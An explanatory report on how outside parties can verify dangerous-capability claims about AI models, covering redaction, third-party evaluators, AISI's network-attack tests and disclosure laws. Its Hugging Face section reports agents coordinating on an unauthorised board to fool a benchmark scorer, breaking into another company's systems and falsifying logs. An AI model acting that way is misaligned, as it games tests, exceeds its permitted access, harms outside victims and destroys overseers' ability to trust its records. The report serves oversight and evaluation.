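|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | Barash and Arnon report the toxin | A new toxin exists and no available antitoxin works |
| December 2014 | Government scientists publish the sequence, and the CDC announces that stockpiled antitoxin works | Treatment probably exists, but the full test results are unpublished |
| June 2015 | The CDC and Wisconsin team publishes its tests | Existing antitoxin works in mice and cells |
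| December 2019 | Fan and colleagues review the treatment | Antitoxin works, but patients may need much more of it |

The CDC and Wisconsin test was an independent rebuild in this reference's terms, since it used the original strain but a different antitoxin. Maslanka told CIDRAP that the Californians had used an older military product, which may have been less potent, though she called this a guess. The original claim was that nothing worked, and such a claim is only as strong as the list of things tried. The same limit applies when a company reports that no safeguard can stop its model from answering dangerous questions.

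The retest lowered the threat but did not remove it. In *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (2019), Fan, Barash, Arnon and colleagues note that neutralising the new toxin takes about 500 times as much of the standard antitoxin as neutralising type A1, and they warn that one vial might be inadequate for some patients. So although the earlier claim that no antitoxin works was exaggerated, it would also be misleading to say only that existing antitoxin works.

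### What the delay cost

For 14 months, the public record described the toxin as untreatable. The CDC then announced that it was treatable, but scientists could not read the full test for another six months. In a commentary summarised by CIDRAP, Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of NSABB, praised the journal for spreading the warning while leaving out what an attacker would need. But he thought the Californians could have sent the strain to other laboratories sooner, perhaps even before publication. He also objected to withholding the sequence from everyone, when they could have shared it in confidence with teams trying to understand the toxin. Instead, other scientists had to sequence it again.

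The delay in sharing the strain probably mattered more than the missing sequence. A laboratory needs the bacteria to test an antitoxin against the toxin, and the CDC and Wisconsin team had them. The missing sequence made the result harder to explain and led other researchers to duplicate work. For an AI test, the equivalent of the strain would be access to the model, which reviewers may need more urgently than the confidential parts of the report.

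The California department told CIDRAP that the situation was unusual for it and that, with no immediate threat, it had chosen to proceed carefully. That is a fair defence of the decision in 2013, when the toxin seemed untreatable, but a weaker defence of the time it took to let others check this.

The condition for ending the secrecy also assumed that the claim was true. The journal planned to publish the sequence once someone had developed a type H antitoxin, Branswell reported in *Scientific American*. Since an existing antitoxin worked, nobody needed to develop one. If everyone had followed the plan literally, the sequence might have stayed secret indefinitely because of a mistake that outside testing was needed to correct. Keim suggested giving the data to a third party without a conflict of interest, or setting a release date. It would be reckless to set a release date for a recipe that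 stays dangerous, but reasonable to set a date for reviewing its secrecy.

### Protein design: a third party controls access

In a 2025 study, Microsoft researchers examined whether AI protein-design tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA-screening software would miss them. Companies that make DNA to order use this software to check whether a customer has asked for part of a known toxin or pathogen. The researchers published their findings but kept the sensitive data out of the paper, and a third party releases it to applicants it has vetted.

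An outside gatekeeper has less reason to turn away a critic, which addresses one of Keim's worries, that scientists may refuse to share data with rivals and call it caution. But giving qualified people access to the data doesn't by itself raise a study above "asserted" on the scale for grading claims. At least one of them has to examine the data and report what they found.

In 2013, Casadevall and colleagues asked who counts as a "responsible scientist", how others would confirm redacted work, and who would preserve the data for future generations. An AI developer that promises access "on request" should answer the same questions in advance. It should also publish how many people applied, how many it accepted and how long they waited, so that others can tell whether it is granting access or in effect refusing it.

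### Redacting a report so that readers can still judge it

Evaluators who redact a report well give outsiders something to test and tell them what is missing. They can do much of this with a *stand-in task*, which requires similar skills to the dangerous task but has harmless content. For example, evaluators testing whether a model can correct mistakes in a hazardous laboratory procedure could also test it on mistakes in an ordinary teaching exercise, then publish the questions, answers and prompts from that exercise in full. Similarly, in the Oxford proposal, Vishwarupe and colleagues accept the release of substitute data at the public level.

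The harmless stand-in is useful only if success at it predicts success at the hazardous task. Suppose evaluators give both tasks to eight models, and confidential reviewers confirm that the models rank in nearly the same order on each. An outside team could then rerun the stand-in and learn something about performance on the hazardous task. If the rankings differ, the stand-in shows how the test works but is poor evidence of danger. Models may also refuse the hazardous task more often, so evaluators should use the same safeguards for both tasks or count refusals separately.

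The Forum recommends publishing one example question from any private set, with hazardous information such as the name of the virus removed. This takes little effort, yet Reed and colleagues found no sample question in any of the three company reports they assessed. An example lets readers see the format and judge roughly how hard the questions are. But a developer could choose an unusually impressive one, so it would be better if a reviewer picked it at random and the developer then redacted it.

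Evaluators can usually publish results, including human baselines, without the protocols. Even the Forum, which takes a precautionary approach, thinks publishing human performance is unlikely to increase the risk.

Finally, evaluators should give a reason for each gap. A report that merely states that "some details have been removed for safety" could be hiding an answer key, a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. The table shows how an evaluator could explain the gaps in an invented test of laboratory troubleshooting:

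| Material | What the public gets | Reason for the gap | Who has seen the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hazardous questions | One question, chosen by a reviewer, with names removed | Hazardous | A government institute |
| Answer key | How experts wrote and checked it | Hazardous | The same institute |
| 50 stand-in questions | All questions and answers | No gap | Not applicable |
| Prompts that got past refusals | Hours spent and the general approach | Useful to attackers until the developer blocks them | The developer and the institute |
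| Results | All scores, runs, refusals and intervals | No gap | Not applicable |
| Training data | Whether it included virology | Commercial | Nobody outside the developer |

A reader can now see that the institute can check the questions but not the training data. The word "commercial" in the last row shows that the developer chose to withhold the data from a reviewer, so a claim that depends on that data should be weaker. STREAM's rule for sensitive omissions rewards a similar practice.

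### Harmless details that add up

An evaluator who checks a report line by line can still give away a secret, because facts that are harmless separately may identify something together. Suppose a report redacts the name of an organism that could be any of 1,000, but mentions three of its traits, each shared by only one in ten of the candidates. If the traits are independent, one leaves about 100 candidates, two leave about ten, and all three leave about one, so the report effectively reveals the name.

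The facts may also come from different documents. A system card might describe the type of task, a conference paper the equipment, and a job advertisement the specialist hired to write the questions. Each author could follow the rules and still contribute to the leak. Similarly, the individually well-known steps of a hazardous procedure may become dangerous once someone puts them in the right order and marks which ones matter.

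NSABB made this kind of judgement about Fouchier's paper. The majority was willing to have the data published, but warned that the paper should not include further information that would let someone build a virus with both dangerous properties. So whether a new fact was safe to add depended on what the paper already contained.

The Forum's tiers are weaker here because they mostly classify one item at a time. They do let evaluators withhold the exact branch of biology, or describe participants only in general terms, if the results require it. It is safer for one reviewer to read the whole report alongside everything the organisation has already published on the test, keep a list of what is public, and repeat the check before any delayed release.

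Evaluators can also abuse the argument. Almost any fact might be hazardous when combined with another, so a developer could use the argument to justify withholding even the number of runs. A developer that makes the argument should therefore have to tell the confidential reviewers which combination is dangerous and why, or publish the fact if it can't.

### The case for more openness

Supporters of openness argue that redaction prevents others from repeating a study, removes data that support its conclusions and breaks with a tradition of free access. Casadevall and colleagues list these arguments and add that data may later prove useful in ways nobody can foresee. The botulinum case seems to support openness, since an alarming claim stood until outsiders tested it. A small group of vetted reviewers may also share assumptions or depend on the same companies for work. Vishwarupe and colleagues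 concede that the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with the companies under review.

The laboratories that corrected the botulinum claim were vetted and worked from restricted material. The case therefore supports giving several independent teams access quickly, but it gives little support to publishing a hazardous sequence while its discoverers still believe that no treatment exists. The argument for openness is much stronger for run counts, success rules and refusals, because developers have no good reason to show these only to a panel.

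### The case for more secrecy

An evaluator can release a withheld detail later but can't take back a published one. NSABB strongly favours unrestricted communication in general, but accepts that some information is so dangerous that no benefit could justify releasing it. Even a good summary can draw attention to a danger, and each additional reviewer could leak the details. On this view, testers should tell the government and publish nothing until a defence exists. Fouchier, whose own paper had caused the bird-flu dispute, asked about the botulinum study, "Why rush now?" According to Branswell, Fouchier thought the team could have waited until an antitoxin was ready.

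David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, answered that the finding was important enough to tell scientists about. Later events strengthened his reply because they showed that the national stockpile already held a suitable antitoxin. A team that had waited for a new one would have waited unnecessarily because it had misdiagnosed the problem. Total secrecy also leaves the testers' mistakes uncorrected while officials act on them, perhaps by paying for an unnecessary treatment or restricting a harmless model.

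Vishwarupe and colleagues rely on secure rooms, access logs and a ban on copies, which reduce the risk of leaks but can't eliminate it. For the most dangerous material, a developer may be right to refuse access even to a confidential panel. It can still publish the claim, the number of runs and the reason for refusing, and accept that outsiders have no grounds to treat the result as established.

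## Confirmation by outside evaluators

When the public can't see the evidence for a claim, it has to rely on someone who can. An *outside evaluator* is a person or organisation, separate from the developer, that checks a claim using a model or records the public can't access. Outside evaluators include nonprofit research groups, government institutes, and security firms that the developer hires. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), such checks can help confirm developers' safety claims and make the methods more independent.

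### From the question to the finding

An outside check has five steps, and each gives the developer some influence over the result:

| Step | What the evaluator does | What can weaken the check |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the question | Writes down the exact claim, the period it covers and what would count against it | The developer rules awkward questions out of scope |
| Get access | Obtains the right model version and the logs | The developer picks the logs, or leaves safeguards on |
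| Run or observe the test | Chooses the tools, prompts and number of attempts, or watches the developer's staff run the test | The evaluator has too little time or computing power |
| Let the developer review the draft | Asks it to mark hazardous or confidential details | The developer also removes unfavourable results |
| Publish a finding | States the result, the terms of access and what is missing | The developer can veto publication |

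Even honest evaluators can underestimate how dangerous a model is if a short deadline limits elicitation or active safeguards cause refusals.

Payment can affect any of the steps. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading developers pay into a common fund instead. A company could then not punish a critical evaluator by withholding payment, though the industry would still be paying for its own assessments.

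An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs its permission to test an unreleased model, which NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes as a lopsided power dynamic. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) judges independence by the whole arrangement, including whether evaluators can publish, repeat and continue their work. It found no public record of how long Kenya's access lasted in a joint test of AI agents, or of whether Kenya could renew it. An evaluator whose access ends with the test can't check a later correction.

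A developer's veto over publication does the most damage, because readers never learn that a blocked report existed. A right to review the draft is much less harmful if the developer can remove only hazardous or confidential details and the evaluator then states whether the cuts affect the conclusion.

### AEF-1 and SecureBio's practices

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to set minimum terms for these checks. Its standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, dates from 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*, a page from the nonprofit that founded and chairs the Forum. SecureBio, which developed the virology test that several companies use, helped write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it applies the standard:

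| Subject in AEF-1 | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | It asks for a version close to the one the developer will release, and for one without safety filters or safety training. If its access was inadequate, it reports this publicly. |
| Conflicts of interest | It accepts money to cover the cost of some assessments, but never on terms that depend on the result. It discloses whether it was paid. |
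| Control of the analysis | It chooses the methods and writes its own public report. Developers see the report first and can identify confidential business information. |
| Methods and results | It publishes the tests, scaffolds, tools, settings and scores, and the dates on which it had access. |
| Sensitive information | It withholds hazardous details and trade secrets, and states whether this materially affects its conclusions. Developers can't use redaction to hide poor results. |

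SecureBio adds other practices, mostly to stop developers from training models on its tests. It withholds some questions from everyone outside the organisation and compares models' scores on those questions with their scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the questions others have seen may have learned the answers. SecureBio also puts *canary strings*, distinctive pieces of text, into its tests so it can search for leaked copies. It gives developers overall scores rather than results for each question, which makes it harder to train for particular tasks. Where the results are suitable for publication, SecureBio issues its own report or statement alongside the developer's, and it corrects errors publicly.

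SecureBio cites its pre-release assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a recent example of this work. Under its stated practices, SecureBio would have asked OpenAI for a version without safeguards, run the tests by its own methods and shown OpenAI any public report in advance. OpenAI could have refused to provide that version, so anyone citing the assessment should check which versions SecureBio received.

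These are SecureBio's descriptions of its own conduct, under a standard that it helped to write. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the Forum's members are too closely tied to the AI industry through their funders and staff. One of his examples is Guidelight, whose chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. His follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists gaps in AEF-1:

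- Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they assess, but AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them.
- An evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- An evaluator may soften its findings in the hope of being invited back.

Stricter rules could close the first three gaps, but the last is harder to close as long as developers choose who gets access. The gaps don't show that any particular finding is wrong, and a former employee may be a company's harshest critic. But they are reasons to prefer findings from several evaluators with different funders.

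The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on AI companies to let evaluators from several organisations work inside them and report where they disagree. It also says that the companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them. The letter is not binding, and lawmakers are only beginning to decide what to require.

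### The AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview

Government institutes can sometimes test a model that the public can't use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's computer network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI instructed the model to attack and gave it initial access to the network.

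Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the attack in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps. No model had completed the attack before. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in six of ten runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten runs. The earlier version had never completed it because it got stuck on the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial ones.

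The rise from three to six successes is weak evidence of improvement. By Wilson's formula, the true success rate was probably between 11% and 60% for the earlier version and between 31% and 83% for the newer one. If the nine successes had been split at random between two sets of ten runs, the sets would have differed by three or more about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. A threat assessment should state which version it means, because either 30% or 60% could correctly be reported as the success rate of Mythos Preview.

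AISI built its own task instead of rerunning Anthropic's examples, and neither account of the test mentions the FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaws or the Firefox exploits. The test is therefore an independent check of the general claim that Mythos Preview can carry out attacks that earlier models could not. If Anthropic scored its Firefox trials too generously, that could not have affected AISI's count. AISI also tested Mythos Preview itself, whereas AISLE and others had to use different models, which was the main weakness of their tests.

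The general claim therefore qualifies as "rebuilt by others", at least for weakly defended networks. Anthropic's statement that the model wrote the FreeBSD exploit without human help remains "asserted", because success on a simulated network doesn't show whether a human helped write that exploit months earlier.

The success rates don't carry over to real companies, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. But the model was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million *tokens*, the small units of text that models read and write, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better against the same network. AISI's accounts also leave out the terms on which Anthropic gave it access, so readers can't tell whether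 the company could review the findings before publication.

### Anthropic's 94.2%

Outside evaluators can also check a sample of a developer's results. Anthropic hired six security firms to examine possible software flaws that its models had found. The firms try to reproduce each flaw and judge whether it is real and how serious it is. These are the totals on Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November 2026, for Mythos Preview and other Claude models together:

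| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms judged 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed (94.2%) to be real. Because they reviewed so many, the Wilson interval is narrow (93.6% to 94.8%), but it applies only to findings like the ones they reviewed. They reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and the other 31,590 could be quite different.

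The share of all candidates that are real flaws could range from 16%, if none of the remaining candidates are real, to 99%, if all of them are. The true figure is presumably between these extremes, but the 94.2% rate among reviewed candidates doesn't show where. Applying that rate to the remaining candidates would give nearly 30,000 more real flaws, a number that no reviewer has checked.

The extrapolation would be sound if Anthropic had chosen the 6,376 at random, but it doesn't claim to have. It gives priority to critical and high-severity flaws when reporting to maintainers, which could raise or lower the rate. Serious memory errors may be easy to confirm because the program crashes, which would make the reviewed findings more reliable than the rest, but a model may also exaggerate the severity of its mistakes, which would make the reviewed findings less reliable. The mix of models and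 programs may also have changed over the year.

Reviewing a modest random sample would give a better estimate of how many unreviewed candidates are real than reviewing thousands more in priority order. If the firms randomly selected 400 unreviewed candidates and found 320 to be real, the 95% confidence interval for the share of real candidates in the whole unreviewed group would be about 76% to 84%, regardless of the order Anthropic used for its other reviews.

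"Real" is also broad here. The 6,009 include flaws already reported by others and some that maintainers may never fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the affected code. Anthropic cautions that the firms may have made mistakes and that their verdicts are only one proxy for impact. Its description of the process doesn't name the firms, so a writer who relies on it can't grade the total as "shown to named reviewers".

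The firms did not review 3,225 (63%) of the 5,087 reports that Anthropic sent to maintainers, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that these reports may contain false positives. Meanwhile, it was holding back many confirmed flaws because it and its partners lacked the capacity to report them.

Patches provide a separate check, since maintainers seldom repair a program that isn't broken. Anthropic calls them a more reliable measure than the firms' verdicts, but a slow one. Many maintainers may not have got to the other reports yet, so the 629 patches don't show that those reports were false. The 94.2% figure doesn't show that nearly all of them were true either. Anthropic doesn't divide the patches between reviewed and unreviewed reports, so they can't show how much the outside review improved accuracy.

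### Reading the logs of the Hugging Face attack

Some incidents are too dangerous to repeat. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can build exploits, when hundreds of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A realistic rerun could have harmed another company. After the incident, OpenAI also shut down and encrypted the main model involved, an internal prototype, and closed it to researchers.

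Investigators therefore had to work from records. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. Their joint account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), also appears on Redwood Research's website, but both copies describe the same investigation.

OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did, including their written reasoning. By matching messages to transcripts, the investigators worked out who had written what and in what order. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked so that they could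 fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

To test whether they had the full record, the investigators also drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, though gaps within individual transcripts lowered the share they could see to a little over 90%. Anthropic's dashboard has no such estimate for its unreviewed flaws.

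Evidence from outside OpenAI supported one date. Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access at that time. Outsiders could not make this comparison in the GTG-1002 case because they had neither the AI company's logs nor a victim's account.

Logs are less useful for estimating how often something would happen again. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the board had usually been looking for a way to cheat, so this figure doesn't measure the model's overall propensity to join. To learn what an ordinary agent would do, the investigators would have needed to run the model under different conditions, which they could not do.

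The agents had also tried to tamper with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries. The entries the investigators noticed were all small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler changes. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to a system that held the board, and OpenAI copied the messages a day later. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages. Developers can reduce this doubt by keeping a copy of the logs where the systems under test can't reach it.

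The investigators had six days and more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had used the same model. The analysis agents made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for an early chart, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case they failed to make clear that an attacking agent had acted deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

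### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, six similar to ones METR had already proposed for such incidents and one added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. However, nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 July as the start. The investigation did not cover similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, or a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

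OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. It first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators noted gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. It also had to turn off its filters against hacking content, which had interfered with the analysis. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

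METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. They could not have analysed so much material in six days without the credits. The credits are a smaller conflict of interest than a fee of the same size, since METR could not spend them on salaries, but they still made the investigation depend on the company it concerned.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and cut some details of how the prototype was trained and used. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. This assurance is more useful from them than a similar one would be from OpenAI.

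They also admitted to the pressure that Bak-Coleman describes. While drafting, they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong thread about the report, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. METR wants investigations to go further and trace such behaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

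OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. The report says that the METR and Redwood assessment informed OpenAI's analysis, and that OpenAI engaged the security firm CrowdStrike and others to validate key findings. The METR and Redwood investigators had not seen the report before publication and did not check its claims. Where the two accounts agree, both may be relying on the same logs.

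Threat assessors can grade the agents' coordination as "shown to named reviewers". They can grade the break-in as "observed in use" because Hugging Face detected it on its own systems. The investigation did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix them, so it provides no support for OpenAI's claims about the repairs it has made since.

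## What the law requires developers to keep and disclose

METR and Redwood Research could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had kept its agents' transcripts and chose to share them. Few laws would have required it to do either. California and New York make large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments, but neither state makes them keep enough detail for an official or auditor to repeat a test. The European Union's rules come closer to requiring that, and a proposed federal law in the United States would give outside reviewers more access than any state does.

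### The clause New York dropped

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally contained a rule requiring large developers to record the specific tests and results behind any assessment of an advanced model, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Developers had to keep this information for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The rule appeared in a version that the State Senate printed in early June 2025, and it was still in the bill when the Senate passed it on 12 June (date from the Open States bill history).

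A developer that followed this rule would have kept much of what belongs in a reproduction record, including the task, the tools and the scoring. But the rule was weak because developers had to record the information only "as and when reasonably possible", and the clause named nobody outside the company who could inspect it. The bill had also required developers to hire outside auditors until lawmakers removed that requirement in an earlier amendment, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

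The rule about test records was also dropped. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026. The amendment, printed as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the whole article from 1 January 2027 with one that contains no duty to keep test records.

The most likely reason is that New York wanted to match California, whose law has no such duty. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, says the amendment brought the Act closer to California's law. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* likewise describes the two states as having largely converged on one framework. Neither article gives a specific reason for dropping the clause, so it is unclear whether anyone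 objected to it or it was lost when New York adopted California's wording.

### Published summaries in New York and California

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Both states' laws apply to *frontier models*, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

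When such a developer releases a new frontier model in New York, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its own safety framework. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. California uses the same definition and nearly the same reporting rules.

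A developer's summary could be as short as this invented example: "We assessed whether the model could copy itself to another machine. It did not reach our threshold. An outside firm took part." An official who read it could not tell which version the firm tested, what tools the model had, how many runs there were or how many the model refused. The developer's published framework would fill one gap, because it must explain how the developer sets thresholds. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, adds that neither law explicitly requires any specific test, so it is unclear how much testing is enough.

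### When the duty to keep information applies

New York and California both let developers black out parts of the documents they publish. New York allows this to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and California's grounds are much the same. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

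This duty covers only information that the developer removed from a published document. A developer that publishes a detailed account of a test with the prompts blacked out has to keep the prompts, but one that publishes a three-sentence summary that never mentioned them has redacted nothing and has nothing to keep. A developer that writes less therefore has to preserve less, although anyone trying to reconstruct the test would want the opposite.

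The period is also shorter than the one New York first proposed. If a developer released a model on 1 January 2027 and withdrew it three years later, the original clause would have required it to keep the test records until the start of 2035. Under the amended Act, it could discard the redacted material at the start of 2032 if the five years run from publication, which the Act doesn't specify. The Act also gives no official an express right to see the material, although the attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

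Officials receive some information that the public doesn't. Every three months, large developers must send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. In New York, developers submit this summary confidentially and it is exempt from the state's public-records law, although Gluck at one point describes it as something developers publish. Because it is only a summary, it has the same gaps as the public version.

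Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York's form requires the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Most tests of dangerous capabilities would not trigger a report. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack would have met that definition.

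### The ban on false statements

Both states prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The ban applies to alarming claims as well as reassuring ones. In New York it isn't limited to the documents the Act requires, so it could cover a blog post or an interview. The ban does not apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

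The ban is a limited check on demonstrations. A company's exaggerated account of one hacking campaign might not count as a statement about catastrophic risk, because few campaigns threaten 50 lives or a billion dollars. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the penalty clause names only large developers. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

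Enforcement would also be difficult without records. If a company stated in 2027 that its model could not copy itself, and a prosecutor doubted this in 2030, the best evidence would be the original transcripts and settings. If the company had lawfully deleted them, it could still argue that its statement was reasonable at the time.

Employee reports are one other source of evidence for prosecutors in California. State law protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. An employee could therefore reveal that a published summary left out failed safeguards or an alarming test. The RAISE Act has no such protection, but New York's new oversight office can make rules, and the Act specifically allows it to consider further reporting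 or publication requirements. The office could require fuller accounts of tests without new legislation.

### What European officials can see

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document how they evaluated them. The EU's Code of Practice for such models, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it meets the Act's requirements.

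Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a *model report* by the time it releases a model. The report describes how the developer ran each relevant evaluation, including the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compares the results with human baselines where these exist. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the AI Office can request more. STREAM covers many of the same fields, but the model report is written for a regulator.

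An official could learn far more about a test from this report than from an American summary. Because the samples are random, a developer can't pick its most reassuring transcripts, but five are too few to detect an occasional fault reliably. If the scoring program had misjudged one run in ten, five random samples would include none of the misjudged runs 59% of the time. The official would need the full set of logs to recalculate a success rate.

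Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after release. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks, and may remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate models partly makes up for incomplete records, because an official who can't reconstruct an old test may be able to run a new one, but it helps less if the developer has withdrawn or changed the model.

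### Audits in the proposed federal law

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would create a national system of audits. The text dated 22 July 2026 leaves the bill number and committee blank. The bill binds nobody unless Congress passes it, and the first audits would not be due until at least a year after that.

The bill would close one gap in the state laws by letting a federal official see redacted material without having to sue for it. A developer that redacted a published report would have to send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and keep the redacted information for at least five years. But the developer could still leave details out of the report altogether, and it would not have to send those.

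Two kinds of outside review would partly address this:

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, in three years |
| Question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
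| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who does it | A third party with no financial ties beyond its fee | An organisation that the Under Secretary has licensed |
| How long the full report is kept | While a model is deployed, plus five years | At least five years |

Both kinds of reviewer would have access to unredacted material and staff. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it had promised without discovering that the tests were poor. The licensed verifiers would be better placed to notice this. They would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. They would also have to describe any limits on their access. OpenAI's control over the account by METR and Redwood shows why these two rules matter.

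The verifiers and the developer would have to keep the report and "materials supporting the report." This requirement is the nearest equivalent in enacted or proposed American law to New York's dropped clause. The bill doesn't define these materials. They would presumably include the logs of a dangerous-capability test if the verifier had relied on them, but might not if the verifier had read only the company's summary.

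The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". The bill defines an assessment as a verifier's review of the developer's framework, governance and safeguards, so this power applies directly to the verifier's conclusions. It would cover a developer's claim about what its model can do only if those conclusions depended on that claim.

The bill is stricter than New York's law on incident reporting but looser on false statements. Any loss of control over a frontier model would be a reportable incident, whether or not it hurt anyone, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. The ban on false statements would cover only inaccuracies that a developer knowingly put in the report accompanying a new model, so it would not apply to an exaggerated blog post.

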